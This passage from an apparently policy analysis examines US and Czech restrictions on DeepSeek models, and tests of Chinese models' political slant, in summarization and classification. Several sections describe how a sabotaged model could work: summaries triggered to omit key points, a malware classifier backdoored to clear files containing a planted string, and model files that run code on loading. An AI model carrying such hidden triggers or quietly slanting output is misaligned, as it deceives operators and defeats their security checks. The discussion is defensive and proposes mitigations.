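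### Which of the stated risks apply to self-hosted weights

DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", according to Chan (2026), in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*. Most of the specific risks in the order come from DeepSeek's hosted service and its app:

| Risk in the order | DeepSeek's own app or API | Self-hosted weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese authorities could reach data on DeepSeek's servers in China | Yes | No, because prompts do not go there |
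| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal information and may let it track users' devices | Yes | No, because users need no account |
| DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Yes, for the app | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes |

The evidence is also strongest for the hosted service. Bot Mutiny reports that the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a congressional committee's report and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure. A privacy policy is good evidence of what a company collects, and researchers can take an app apart to see what it does. For the models themselves, DHS says only what they "may contain". Agencies can scan a model's files for ordinary malware, as the first section explained. Deliberate sabotage in the weights is much harder to find, but it is possible in any model whose maker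 an agency does not trust.

The order's argument about Chinese law has the same limit. DHS objects that the Chinese legal system gives the state's cyber and intelligence services "extensive authority" to access private companies' infrastructure. That is a reason to keep federal data off DeepSeek's servers, but it does not apply to a copy of the model on an agency's own server. The broader argument that Beijing could order DeepSeek to build sabotage into its next release would apply there. The Commerce Department made roughly that argument about Kaspersky. Section 1532 contains no argument about Chinese law, though it seems to assume one by covering every AI company with its legal home in China.

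The government may have reasons for the order that it has not published. The council can consider non-public information, and DHS says it reviewed evidence along with the council's recommendation. According to EconoTimes, the public order does not report a confirmed breach. Secret evidence about the models could justify more than the public text does, but outsiders cannot judge whether it does.

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from American models. Companies can use such material to train their own models. The order, dated July, does not cite this separate complaint because the agencies published it later. If the accusation is true, it is a reason to distrust DeepSeek as a business, but it does not make a DeepSeek model more dangerous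 to run.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

This phrase determines how far the order extends beyond DeepSeek's own products, and the published accounts of the order give no definition. Suppose an American company sells an agency a program that sorts job applications. The company might have used DeepSeek in any of these ways:

- The program sends each application to DeepSeek's API.
- The program runs DeepSeek's weights on the company's American servers.
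- The program runs a derived model, such as a Llama model that DeepSeek retrained.
- The program runs a model that the company trained partly on text from a DeepSeek model.
- The company's programmers asked a DeepSeek model to write some of the code, and the finished program contains no AI.

The first two cases almost certainly fall under the order. The third probably does too, since the finished program still depends on DeepSeek's training. In the fourth case, DeepSeek has influenced the model only through its outputs, which could in theory have passed on some unwanted behaviour, but the link is much weaker. The last case fits the words "developed using" very well, even though the agency would never run a DeepSeek model. Code from a DeepSeek model could contain a security flaw, but people can test the code and read it in a way that they cannot read weights.

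The broader readings are difficult to enforce. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects DeepSeek to be very hard to track in third-party products. An agency can search its own computers for DeepSeek's app or block the company's web address. But it has to ask a supplier which model runs on the supplier's servers or what the supplier's programmers used last year, and the supplier may not know. The Commerce Department dealt with a similar problem in cars by making manufacturers declare that they comply. A cautious government supplier may forbid its staff to use DeepSeek for anything, which would extend the ban well beyond federal computers without any official deciding to extend it.

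A narrower definition would be easier to check. DHS could limit the phrase to products that contain or call a DeepSeek model, or a model derived from one, at the time the agency uses them. That would exclude code that a DeepSeek model once helped to write.

Section 1532 does not use the phrase, but it has the same problem. It covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek, which should include the Llama versions that DeepSeek trained itself. If an American company downloads DeepSeek's weights and trains them further, the section does not specify whether the result is still DeepSeek's, a "successor", or the American company's own model.

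### The same ban for the archive and the servers

If an agency wanted a DeepSeek model for the two jobs in the first section, a summarizer on a disconnected machine and an agent with control of live servers, both rules would treat the jobs identically. Changing the developer makes a difference, however:

| | Offline summarizer, DeepSeek weights | Server agent, DeepSeek weights | Server agent, Kimi weights |
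| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence Department (Section 1532) | Banned without a waiver | Banned without a waiver | Allowed unless the secretary issues guidance |
| Civilian agencies (Order 2026-01) | Banned without an exception | Banned without an exception | Outside the order |

The offline summarizer is banned, although none of the data risks cited in the order apply to it and it could do little harm even if someone had sabotaged the model. The Kimi agent could do far more damage, yet neither rule bans it automatically. Other security rules may well stop an agency from giving Kimi control of its servers, but these two rules alone would let an official replace a low-risk use of one Chinese model with a dangerous use of another.

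### Whether waivers amount to tiers

Waivers and exceptions could soften the ban for safer uses, but their grounds mostly concern how badly the government needs the model, so the uses most likely to qualify may be among the most dangerous. The summarizer is very safe, but it would probably get no waiver from the defence secretary, because saving a clerk some time isn't mission-critical, and it is neither research nor a military operation. A server agent that keeps an important network running has a much better claim under "mission critical functions".

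The conditions attached to a waiver address risk. The defence secretary must take steps to reduce it, and a civilian agency could tell CISA that it would keep its model offline. But both kinds of waiver first require a need for the model. A tiered rule would make safety sufficient for some uses, so an agency with a disconnected model would not have to show that its work was vital. The Czech warning, for example, exempts disconnected models in advance.

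The order's 60-day limit makes its exceptions even less like tiers. The exceptions helped agencies that already had a DeepSeek product in July and could quickly explain why they needed it. An agency that thinks of a safe use in 2027 has no obvious way to apply for an exception. The homeland security secretary must review the order within a year and every year after that, and could use a review to add a lasting exemption.

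The bans are particularly awkward for testing. Section 1532 allows waivers for research and evaluation, but the civilian order includes neither among its examples of a compelling justification. CAISI is part of a civilian department, Commerce, so on a plain reading it would need an exception to keep DeepSeek's weights on its own computers. A national interest argument would probably be enough, but a standing exemption for testers would have been simpler and would not depend on anyone applying by September.

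CISA could still create something like a tiered rule through individual decisions. If it approved several offline uses on similar conditions and published its reasons, other agencies would know what to expect.

### China's response and the prospects for a challenge

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about the order at a briefing on 20 October. She said that China opposes "overstretching" the idea of national security and politicizing technology and trade, and promised to protect Chinese companies' legitimate interests. Chan reports that DeepSeek did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. China could make the same objection to any restriction based on a model's origin. The objection has some force against the ban on offline copies, for which the public security argument is weak, but very little against the ban on DeepSeek's hosted service. Few governments would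 let their officials send internal documents to a rival's servers, and whether China is an ally or an enemy has little to do with how a privacy policy works.

Washington has been more careful about measures that would hurt DeepSeek directly. An interagency committee approved DeepSeek for the Commerce Department's Entity List in 2025, but the administration held back the listing to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to a June 2026 Reuters story carried by Aaj TV as *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). The DHS order, by contrast, restricts only the government's own use of DeepSeek, not use by private businesses or individuals, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

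A legal challenge to the order would face an unfavourable precedent. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Defence Department's removal of the American company Anthropic from its supply chain. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* attributes the decision to a broad reading of the 2018 law. Judges who give officials that much discretion to exclude a domestic supplier seem unlikely to allow less for a Chinese one.

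### The case for one rule inside government

The best argument for treating all uses alike is that a federal agency often does not know how its staff use a model. One civilian department may have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of suppliers, and all of them can follow a complete ban on DeepSeek. If the department banned only DeepSeek's app and allowed its weights on a disconnected machine, employees would have to understand a distinction that many have never heard of, and some would install the app thinking their agency had approved it. That mistake would send data to China, the risk for which DHS has the best evidence.

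Agencies also share systems and documents, so if one department allowed a DeepSeek model under strict conditions, another might receive a tool built on it and use that tool without those conditions. Contractors often work for several departments at once, and under a single rule they do not need a separate list of permitted uses for each. A single rule also means that CISA does not have to inspect every machine that an agency describes as offline.

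A uniform ban probably places little burden on agencies as long as it names only one developer. An agency that wants to summarize reports can use an American model, or an open-weight model from somewhere else, and lose little. DHS did not estimate the cost of removal, and finding DeepSeek inside other companies' products could be expensive, but deleting a known copy of a model takes minutes. Britain, by comparison, gave its phone companies seven years to remove Huawei's 5G equipment. Other governments have made similar choices about DeepSeek, including South Korea, which restricted it on government computers in February 2025 because of worries about data collection and leaks.

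Supporters of a tiered rule can answer that the government already sorts its computers by sensitivity, and that an agency able to run a classified network can keep one summarizer offline. That argument works only for a department with a good inventory of its systems. The argument for a uniform ban also weakens as the ban covers more developers. If the defence secretary used Section 1532 against every Chinese developer, his department would lose access to most of the strongest open-weight models, including for research and offline work where they might be the best choice. He could then no longer justify ignoring differences between uses by saying that the department loses little, and he would need better evidence about the models themselves than the DeepSeek order contains.

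## The Czech warning and its exemption for disconnected models

The Czech Republic also restricts DeepSeek, but unlike the American Order 2026-01, it exempts models that run locally and cannot contact the company's servers. On 9 July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products in the state administration, and the next day the National Cyber and Information Security Agency (NÚKIB) published a formal warning about them. Both measures include the exemption, so a Czech ministry could use a local DeepSeek model for the offline summarizer described in the first section.

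### What operators must do

NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) covers apps, websites, APIs and other products from DeepSeek and its affiliated companies. It concerns their use on devices that access three kinds of regulated system:

- critical information infrastructure, on which vital services such as the power supply depend
- the information systems of essential services, such as health care and transport
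- "important information systems", which public authorities need for their work

A warning is weaker than a ban. NÚKIB's *Protiopatření podle nového zákona o kybernetické bezpečnosti* (2025), a general guide to the agency's powers, describes a warning as a declaration that a threat exists, which imposes no specific duty by itself. However, the rules on risk management require operators of regulated systems to take warnings into account.

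NÚKIB rated the DeepSeek threat "High", meaning likely to very likely, and operators may not rate it lower. This rating covers only the threat's probability. NÚKIB's *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), a guide to applying the warning, explains that operators also judge how much harm a security breach would do to each system and how vulnerable the system is, then work out the risk from all three and choose security measures to match. An electricity company could in principle be stricter about an engineer's laptop than about a phone with access to very little, but it would struggle to justify keeping DeepSeek's app on either device, because it must assume the threat is likely and can easily find another chatbot.

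Operators must also write the resulting security requirements into their contracts with suppliers, which NÚKIB says does not unlawfully restrict competition. Suppliers matter because a program can send data to DeepSeek's API without its users noticing. NÚKIB thought it very likely that Western companies with no business ties to China would build DeepSeek's products into their own systems, especially if DeepSeek sold below cost.

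Organizations outside the Cybersecurity Act have no duties under the warning. In its English announcement, NÚKIB (2025) advised the public to consider what information they give DeepSeek, and advised people in senior political or decision-making positions not to use the products.

### The separate government ban

The government's resolution of 9 July is stricter than the warning. It gave ministries and other central authorities 30 days to ensure that they and the bodies under them did not use DeepSeek's products for official work. The Record's *DeepSeek a threat to national security, warns Czech cyber agency* reports that the agency's warning prompted the ban. The public bodies covered by the resolution follow it instead of the warning because it has greater legal force, and they have their own guide.

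The ban covers state-owned devices, while the warning covers devices with access to regulated systems. A ministry clerk may not use the DeepSeek app on any state-owned phone, even one that connects to no important system. The warning would apply to a phone at a private hospital only if the phone had access to the hospital's regulated systems.

### Which models are exempt

The warning does not apply to security testing, research or analysis of DeepSeek's products, and testers do not have to request an exception. It also exempts a DeepSeek language model that meets all of these conditions:

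- The model is open source, and its entire source code is publicly available and analysable.
- It runs locally.
- It cannot communicate with any server that DeepSeek or an affiliated company uses.

NÚKIB's announcement gives the same conditions for the government ban but does not mention testing in connection with the ban. The guide to the warning repeats the conditions without defining their terms, and the later general guide does not discuss them.

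The source code condition is the hardest to interpret. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models and the code needed to run them, but not the training data. Weights are not source code in the ordinary sense. If "entire source code" includes everything used to make a model, DeepSeek's models fail the condition and the exemption covers nothing. NÚKIB presumably did not intend that, since it wrote the exemption for DeepSeek's models, so publishing the weights and the code to run them is probably enough.

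That reading makes the exemption usable, but the condition then does little to protect against sabotage. An operator could check every line of the code and still miss harmful behaviour in the weights.

"Locally" is also unclear. It certainly includes a computer in the operator's own building, but it may not include a rented server in a German data centre. Such a server doesn't have to send anything to China, so exempting it would fit the warning's purpose, but a cautious operator would still use its own hardware.

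A model on a computer with internet access would meet the condition about servers if the operator blocked every server that DeepSeek and its affiliates use, but the operator would have trouble listing them all. According to NÚKIB, the DeepSeek app's data also goes to servers belonging to Huawei and China Mobile, and one of the agency's partners found that the app sends data to servers in Russia managed by Zhejiang Taobao Network. Blocking all outgoing connections is simpler and more reliable than maintaining a list of forbidden addresses.

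Masaryk University's cybersecurity team cautions in its *Warning* (2025), published five days after NÚKIB's, that even a local model can send web requests, and so leak data, unless someone blocks its outside communication. The program that runs the model can open a connection, as can any tool attached to it, though the weights themselves cannot. The university suggests network rules or DNS filters, which stop a computer from looking up the addresses of blocked websites. Network rules are safer, because a program that already has a server's numerical address can connect without looking it up.

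The university told its readers about the exemption but still recommended that they avoid DeepSeek's products at work and at home, and pointed them to Microsoft Copilot instead. This is only one example, but it suggests organizations may turn a tiered rule into a near-ban when they pass it on to staff.

### Why the line follows the network

NÚKIB's reasons are mostly about data. Chinese law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work, and the agency concluded that DeepSeek's mobile app almost certainly collects everything users enter and stores it in China. It also traced a hacking campaign against the Czech foreign ministry to a group associated with Chinese intelligence, and cited the campaign as a sign of what Beijing is prepared to do.

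It also found that the app was poorly secured. The iPhone version turns off a protection that prevents phones from sending unencrypted data, and a flaw in the Android version lets malicious apps display fake login screens. Within days of the R1 model's launch, security analysts had discovered an unprotected DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

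Almost none of this applies to a copy of the weights on a machine that cannot reach DeepSeek. Censorship does, but NÚKIB explicitly says it is not part of the justification for the warning. The exemption therefore fits the agency's reasons well. DHS gave similar reasons for its order but also banned offline copies.

One of NÚKIB's legal concerns could still matter after a model is downloaded. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required manufacturers of network products to report security flaws to the industry ministry within two days, and have forbidden them to disclose the flaws to foreign organizations. The industry ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security. If these rules cover the software that DeepSeek publishes with its models, Chinese intelligence could learn of a weakness before Czech users do. An attacker would still need a way to reach the machine, so isolating the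 machine also reduces this risk.

An important advantage of the warning is that an operator can check compliance without understanding the model. A technician can look for a network cable, inspect the firewall or try to open a connection.

### Four uses of DeepSeek

The weakness of this line becomes clear when the uses differ in what the model can do. Suppose that an operator of regulated systems wants to use DeepSeek in four ways, and that the three offline uses meet all the conditions of the exemption:

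| Use | Does the warning apply? | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding recipes in the DeepSeek app on a phone that can open regulated systems | Yes | The app exposes data about the phone and its owner |
| Summarizing reports on a disconnected machine | No | A reader believes a misleading summary |
| Writing code on a disconnected machine | No | Staff install flawed code on other systems |
| Running a water company's pumps as an agent on an isolated network | No | The agent damages equipment or interrupts the supply |

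The recipes themselves are harmless, but the warning is reasonable because the app is on the same phone as more sensitive things. NÚKIB recommends choosing protective measures according to how people use a device and the sensitivity of the data it can reach. This accounts for the ability to read data, which is one part of access, but not for what a model may change or its autonomy.

The coding assistant cannot send anything to DeepSeek, but a programmer may copy the code it writes onto a memory stick and install it on a server connected to the internet. If the code contains a security flaw, isolating the model does not protect the server. The programmer could review and test the code first, but the exemption does not require this.

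The pump agent is the most serious case. Disconnection keeps the water company's data away from China, but the company would worry mainly about its pumps. A saboteur could have set the harmful behaviour to begin on a chosen date, without any message from outside. The agent could also make a mistake. Yet the warning exempts the agent as fully as it exempts the summarizer, and it is stricter about the recipes than about either.

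NÚKIB was writing about one company's products and their handling of data, not setting general rules for AI. An exemption from its warning does not excuse an operator from its other duties. NÚKIB's *Vyhláška o bezpečnostních opatřeních poskytovatele regulované služby v režimu vyšších povinností* (2025), the current security rules for the more important operators, requires a company to limit users' and administrators' access to what they need for their work, test significant changes before putting them into operation, and be able to reverse them. The water company would have to meet these requirements with an agent from any country. Unlike some official guidance on agents, the rules do not set limits according to a model's autonomy.

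### The warning under the new Cybersecurity Act

NÚKIB issued the DeepSeek warning under a 2014 law, which a new Cybersecurity Act replaced in November 2025. The new act, Sbírka zákonů's *Akt č. 264/2025 Sb* (2025), treats earlier warnings as if NÚKIB had issued them under the new law, so the DeepSeek warning carried over with its exemption unchanged.

The act did change who must respond to warnings. It divides regulated organizations into those with higher and lower duties. Organizations with higher duties must consider warnings when they assess their risks, which they do at least once a year and whenever they make a significant change. Those that the act regulates for the first time have a year to start. Organizations with lower duties do not have to include warnings in their risk management, according to NÚKIB, but they may have to reflect them in contracts with suppliers.

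By then NÚKIB had extended the same reasoning far beyond DeepSeek. On 3 September 2025 it issued a warning about sending system and user data to China or to entities based there, and about remote administration by them (NÚKIB (2025)). Its report on 2025 emphasizes this second warning's wide scope. The warning would presumably cover sending prompts to Moonshot's own API, but not running a downloaded copy of Kimi that sends nothing to China.

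The new act also lets NÚKIB impose restrictions that might apply to the pump agent. If the government decides that national security requires it, the agency can set conditions on a supplier's products, or ban them, in the critical parts of strategically important services. These parts include the equipment and software that provide a service's indispensable functions. Such a ban would resemble Britain's exclusion of Huawei from the network core, and would apply whether or not the product could contact its maker. NÚKIB must review each restriction at least every four years, and can allow exceptions if compliance would seriously endanger the service.

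This power may not cover free downloads. The act defines a supplier as someone who provides something to the operator, directly or as a subcontractor. If a software company sold the water company an agent built on DeepSeek's weights, NÚKIB could restrict the software company and might be able to treat DeepSeek as its subcontractor. If the water company's own engineers downloaded the weights and built the agent themselves, DeepSeek might not count as a supplier.

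## How safe offline summarization and classification are

NÚKIB exempted disconnected DeepSeek models because it was mainly worried about where data goes. An offline model's safety in other respects depends on how its output is used. A summary has no effect until somebody acts on it, which usually leaves time to notice a mistake. A classifier, which sorts items into categories, can be more dangerous because another program may act on its output immediately.

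### What a sabotaged summarizer could do

Suppose somebody has sabotaged the model that a ministry's archive uses to summarize reports. Without a network connection or tools, the model can only mislead the clerk who reads the summary.

The simplest way for a summary to mislead is to leave something out. A 60-page audit of a telecoms supplier might contain one paragraph about an unexplained remote-access account. A summary could omit that paragraph and still be accurate in every sentence, so a clerk who checked each sentence against the audit would find nothing wrong. A false statement, such as a claim that the auditors had cleared the account, could do more damage but would be easier to catch. The summary could also mention the account in half a sentence and give a full paragraph to the supplier's excellent customer service.

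Sabotaging summaries through an offline model would be difficult. Nobody outside can tell the model which reports to target or find out whether the sabotage worked. The saboteur has to choose a trigger, such as a company's name, before releasing the model, then hope that the right document arrives and that someone relies on the summary. But a trigger like the name of a large Chinese supplier would turn up in many offices, so the saboteur would not have to target any one of them.

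The damage a bad summary can do depends mostly on how the reader uses it. A clerk who uses summaries to decide which reports to open may miss one report. A minister who reads a summary instead of the audit may sign a bad contract, even though the model is equally isolated in both cases. A person formally approves the result each time, but the minister's approval is a weak check because the minister has not read the audit.

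Translation is harder to check because the reader usually cannot read the original. *Lost in Translation* (2024) examined five online translation services available in China, four of them Chinese and one Microsoft's. All five automatically censored translations, using more than 10,000 distinct rules between them. They typically dropped a line, a sentence or the whole output, and a sentence could disappear without any warning to the reader. These were hosted services, so the result does not show that downloaded models do the same.

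### Evidence of political slant

There is much better evidence of political slant than of sabotage, though nearly all of it comes from asking models questions, not from giving them documents to summarize.

CAISI measures how often a model's answers agree with Chinese Communist Party talking points. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in CAISI's September 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading party claims in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, across the models tested, DeepSeek's repeated four times as many such claims as the American ones.

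In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of questions, so its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528, released about five months before Kimi, scored about the same in Chinese.

These results do not fit well with the claim in *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) that each new Chinese model is more ideologically aligned with the party. In Just Security, Remler attributes this finding to CAISI and says it holds in Mandarin, English and other languages. But CAISI described Kimi as relatively uncensored in every language it tested except Chinese. CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 did not test for party narratives, so it cannot show whether the trend has changed.

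Slant also affects subjects that have little to do with China. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, published in 2026, describes DeepSeek's answers on Estonia and its neighbours. The answers were fairly neutral about Estonia's return to independence in 1991 but became more evasive as the questions approached the present. When the service asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticized China, DeepSeek mentioned no criticism, while Western systems gave recent examples. About 80% of one DeepSeek answer on Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of official Chinese positions, although the question had not mentioned China.

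The Estonian examples are striking, but the service does not give the number of questions, the model version or whether it ran the model locally. (Just Security identifies the model as R1.) A larger experiment, which the Estonian report inspired, supports the general finding. For CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a researcher at this Slovak institute put the same 40 questions about each of 37 countries and territories to four Chinese models, first in English and then in Mandarin. Claude scored each answer by how far material about China had displaced the country in question. The table shows how often that displacement was substantial on the ten most affected topics, leaving out the questions about Taiwan as a country:

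| Model | English | Mandarin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Whether an answer recited Chinese policy depended on the subject of the question, not on China's relations with the country being asked about. Answers often did so when the question was about human rights or political opposition, but almost never when it was about food, geography or education. The exception was Taiwan, where Qwen answered a question about national cuisine by first stating that Taiwan belongs to China.

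CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosting companies may add their own instructions, and asked each question only once in each language. It did not test local copies. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that R1's censorship persists when users run the weights themselves. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97% of these cases and refused in the rest. An operator who looks only for refusals would therefore miss most of the censored answers.

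*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that R1's answers to 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics differed clearly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but answers from the copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not. Amazon's version may have used different settings or included changes to the model. Whatever the reason, an operator should test the copy it will use, with its own settings.

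Retraining reduces slant but may not remove it. In *Guided Intelligence*, written for the research group China Media Project, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of the Chinese Communist Party's guidance.

American and European models are not neutral either. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven developers' models before and after the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. At six of the seven, this training shifted the model's preferences towards the developer's own country or region. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that researchers found two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

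### From answering questions to summarizing documents

Slant should be less likely when a model summarizes a supplied text than when it answers a question by selecting from everything in its training. To slant a summary of a report on Bucha, for example, the model would have to omit or contradict what the report says. It could still do that, but a reader can compare the summary with the report.

The closest available test is about headlines, which compress a document even more than a summary does. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) had four models write neutral headlines about United Nations resolutions that had failed to pass, then measured whether each headline was closer to a supportive or a hostile version. All four models leaned slightly against Russia and slightly towards France, but the average effects were within about 0.04 of zero.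 Alibaba's Qwen3 had the smallest lean on both countries (−0.018 for Russia, compared with −0.037 for a model from the French company Mistral).

One headline test on one Chinese model cannot settle the matter. Qwen also did comparatively well on English questions in the CEIAS experiment, so Kimi or DeepSeek might do worse. The most doubtful case is a ministry that uses a Chinese model to summarize Chinese-language news, an obvious job for such a model. Slant is usually strongest in Chinese, but the tests varied the language of the question, so they don't show what happens when the instruction is in English and only the document is in Chinese.

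A ministry could run a small test to see whether a Chinese model leaves sensitive points out of its summaries. It could take 50 reports on subjects such as Taiwan, minority rights and Chinese suppliers, list the main points of each by hand, and count how many appear in the model's summaries. Running the same reports through an American model would show how many of the omissions are ordinary mistakes.

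### Content rules and sabotage

Chinese regulation can explain most of this slant without a covert operation. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that harms national unity or the country's image. According to CEIAS, developers show that they comply by submitting 2,000 test questions, and the model must either refuse or stay within approved boundaries on at least 90% of them. It can refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions, but the companies probably write those themselves. Developers therefore have good reason to make their models too cautious about anything that sounds political, and that caution may extend to questions about Estonia.

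In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found a pattern that fits this explanation. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time, while the American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so weaker technology cannot explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the rules took effect, refused 10% of the time. Pan and Xu caution that this comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the difference.

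Training data is another possible cause. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) points out that a model trained on censored text may be less likely to reflect the views that censors removed. This could happen without any instruction to the developer, and in an American model as well as a Chinese one.

The Estonian service concluded that Beijing aims to spread a distorted view of the world in the West. China's leaders may well welcome that effect, but the service's examples do not show that anyone designed the answers for Estonians. CEIAS got similar answers about countries on every continent, which suggests that rules written for Chinese users also affect the answers everyone else gets.

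Slant is much easier to find than sabotage because it follows known political themes and appears under ordinary questioning, so an operator can measure it and avoid the affected subjects. Testing for slant does not rule out sabotage, since a model that answers every question about Tiananmen correctly could still contain it. Slant does show that developers build state requirements into their models. That makes it somewhat easier to believe that they would also obey a secret order to add sabotage, but it is not evidence that anyone has given such an order.

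### Classifiers that act as security controls

How strict the rules for a classifier should be depends on how its labels are used. If a shop uses a Chinese model to sort customer comments into "delivery", "price" and "quality", the worst likely result is a misleading chart. A model that screens files for malware, payments for fraud or job applications needs stricter rules, because people and other systems rely on it to decide what to block or reject.

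Suppose a company uses an offline model to check email attachments. The mail server sends the model a copy of each file, the model labels it "safe" or "suspicious", and the server automatically delivers the files labeled safe. The model has no internet connection and cannot open, move or delete anything. In tests it catches 99% of malicious files.

Suppose a company uses a model to scan attachments, and the model catches 99% of malicious files. An ordinary attacker would need about 100 attempts on average to get one file through, and would set off about 99 alarms on the way. A saboteur who had trained the model to call any file safe if it contains a particular 20-character string would need only one attempt. The company could test the model on 50,000 files and still measure a 99% detection rate, because none of them would contain the string. Cutting the model off from the internet would not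 help, because the company itself gives the model the attachment containing the string.

The company can fix this by keeping its existing malware scanner and having the server deliver a file only if both the scanner and the model classify it as safe. The model can then block a file but can't clear one that the scanner has flagged. The planted blind spot removes only the protection that the model added, and the saboteur still has to get past the scanner. The company will see more false alarms, and it must keep the old scanner even when the new model seems better. A bank can similarly hold a payment if either of two independent fraud detection systems flags it.

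Job applications are harder to screen safely because wrongly shortlisting and wrongly rejecting a candidate both do harm. A model with a blind spot could shortlist a hostile insider, and a biased model could reject good candidates whom nobody at the company hears about. Letting the model flag applications as suspicious but never clear them would make the second problem worse. It is safer to have the model sort applications by qualification or experience and have a person decide whom to reject.

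A Chinese model's judgements can also be biased against Chinese people. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models rated statements on some subjects lower when told that a Chinese person had written them. The effect was strong in DeepSeek's reasoning model and in the American model Grok 2. DeepSeek's explanation for one lower rating cited a conflict with China's state-controlled media, apparently on the assumption that a Chinese author would not hold such views. The study tested ratings of opinions, not job applications, but employers would have reason to hide applicants' nationality from any model, whatever its country of origin.

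Classification that looks harmless can also be slanted if the material is political. *Geopolitical Parallax* (2025) compared Chinese and Western models that convert articles into numbers, which software can use to score the articles' quality. On coverage of Palestine, the Western models produced higher scores for subjectivity and the Chinese models produced higher scores for novelty. The comparison does not show which scores were better, but a press office that used them to choose what its minister reads would get a different selection from the Chinese models than from the Western ones.

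### Loading the model file

A model file can harm a computer before the model produces any output, whether the model is meant to summarize reports or run a power station. Some model files use Python's pickle format, which lets a file include code that runs when the computer opens it. Anyone who tampers with such a file can run a program on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

Keeping the machine offline limits this danger but does not remove it. The malicious program could not send documents out, but it could delete or alter them, or copy itself to a memory stick that somebody later plugs into a networked computer. The risk may be greatest before the model is installed in the archive, if an employee first tries it on an ordinary office laptop.

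The archive can avoid most of the problem by accepting only formats such as safetensors, which store a model's numbers without executable instructions. Some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. Staff should not allow this unless someone has read the code. They should also scan the files and first open them on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or important documents. Comparing a file's digital fingerprint with the one the developer published shows whether the file has changed since then, but not whether the original was safe.

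### Which offline uses deserve a low tier

Many offline uses can reasonably go in the lowest tier of a tiered rule, provided that staff load the model safely and the machine stays disconnected:

| Offline use | Low tier? | Further condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorting customer comments | Yes | The labels trigger nothing important |
| Summarizing technical or routine reports | Yes | Readers have the originals and open them before important decisions |
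| Translating routine material | Yes | Someone who knows both languages checks anything that matters |
| Summarizing or translating material about politics or Chinese companies | Only after testing | The operator measures omissions on its own documents and repeats the test for each new version |
| Screening malware or fraud | No | An independent system must also approve each item |
| Screening job applicants | No | A person decides on rejections |

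A second model is a useful check on summaries, because two developers are unlikely to have built in the same trigger or slant. The operator has to make sure that the models are independent, since a product with an American name may be derived from Qwen. But if an office has to run every document through a trusted model as well, it gains little from using the Chinese one. The second check makes most sense for a sample of routine documents and for the few that important decisions depend on.

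The low tier should apply to the whole arrangement, including the people who receive the output. If the archive starts sending its summaries straight to a program that approves suppliers, the model becomes a screening system, even though it still has no network connection or tools of its own. The archive should classify it again before making that change.

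## What tests show about Chinese models as coders and agents

A model's code can run for years on machines the model never has access to, and an agent can change the machines it works on directly. In published tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned certain political subjects, and attackers could hijack DeepSeek's agents far more easily than American ones. Researchers have also planted hidden triggers in their own models. None of these studies found that a Chinese developer had sabotaged a model.

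### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive prompts

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike conducted the coding test, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). Its researchers ran the full R1 model from its published weights, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could affect the results. They compared it with several other models, including two open-weight models from Western companies, with 70 billion and 120 billion parameters. They also tested a smaller version of R1 that DeepSeek made by retraining a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

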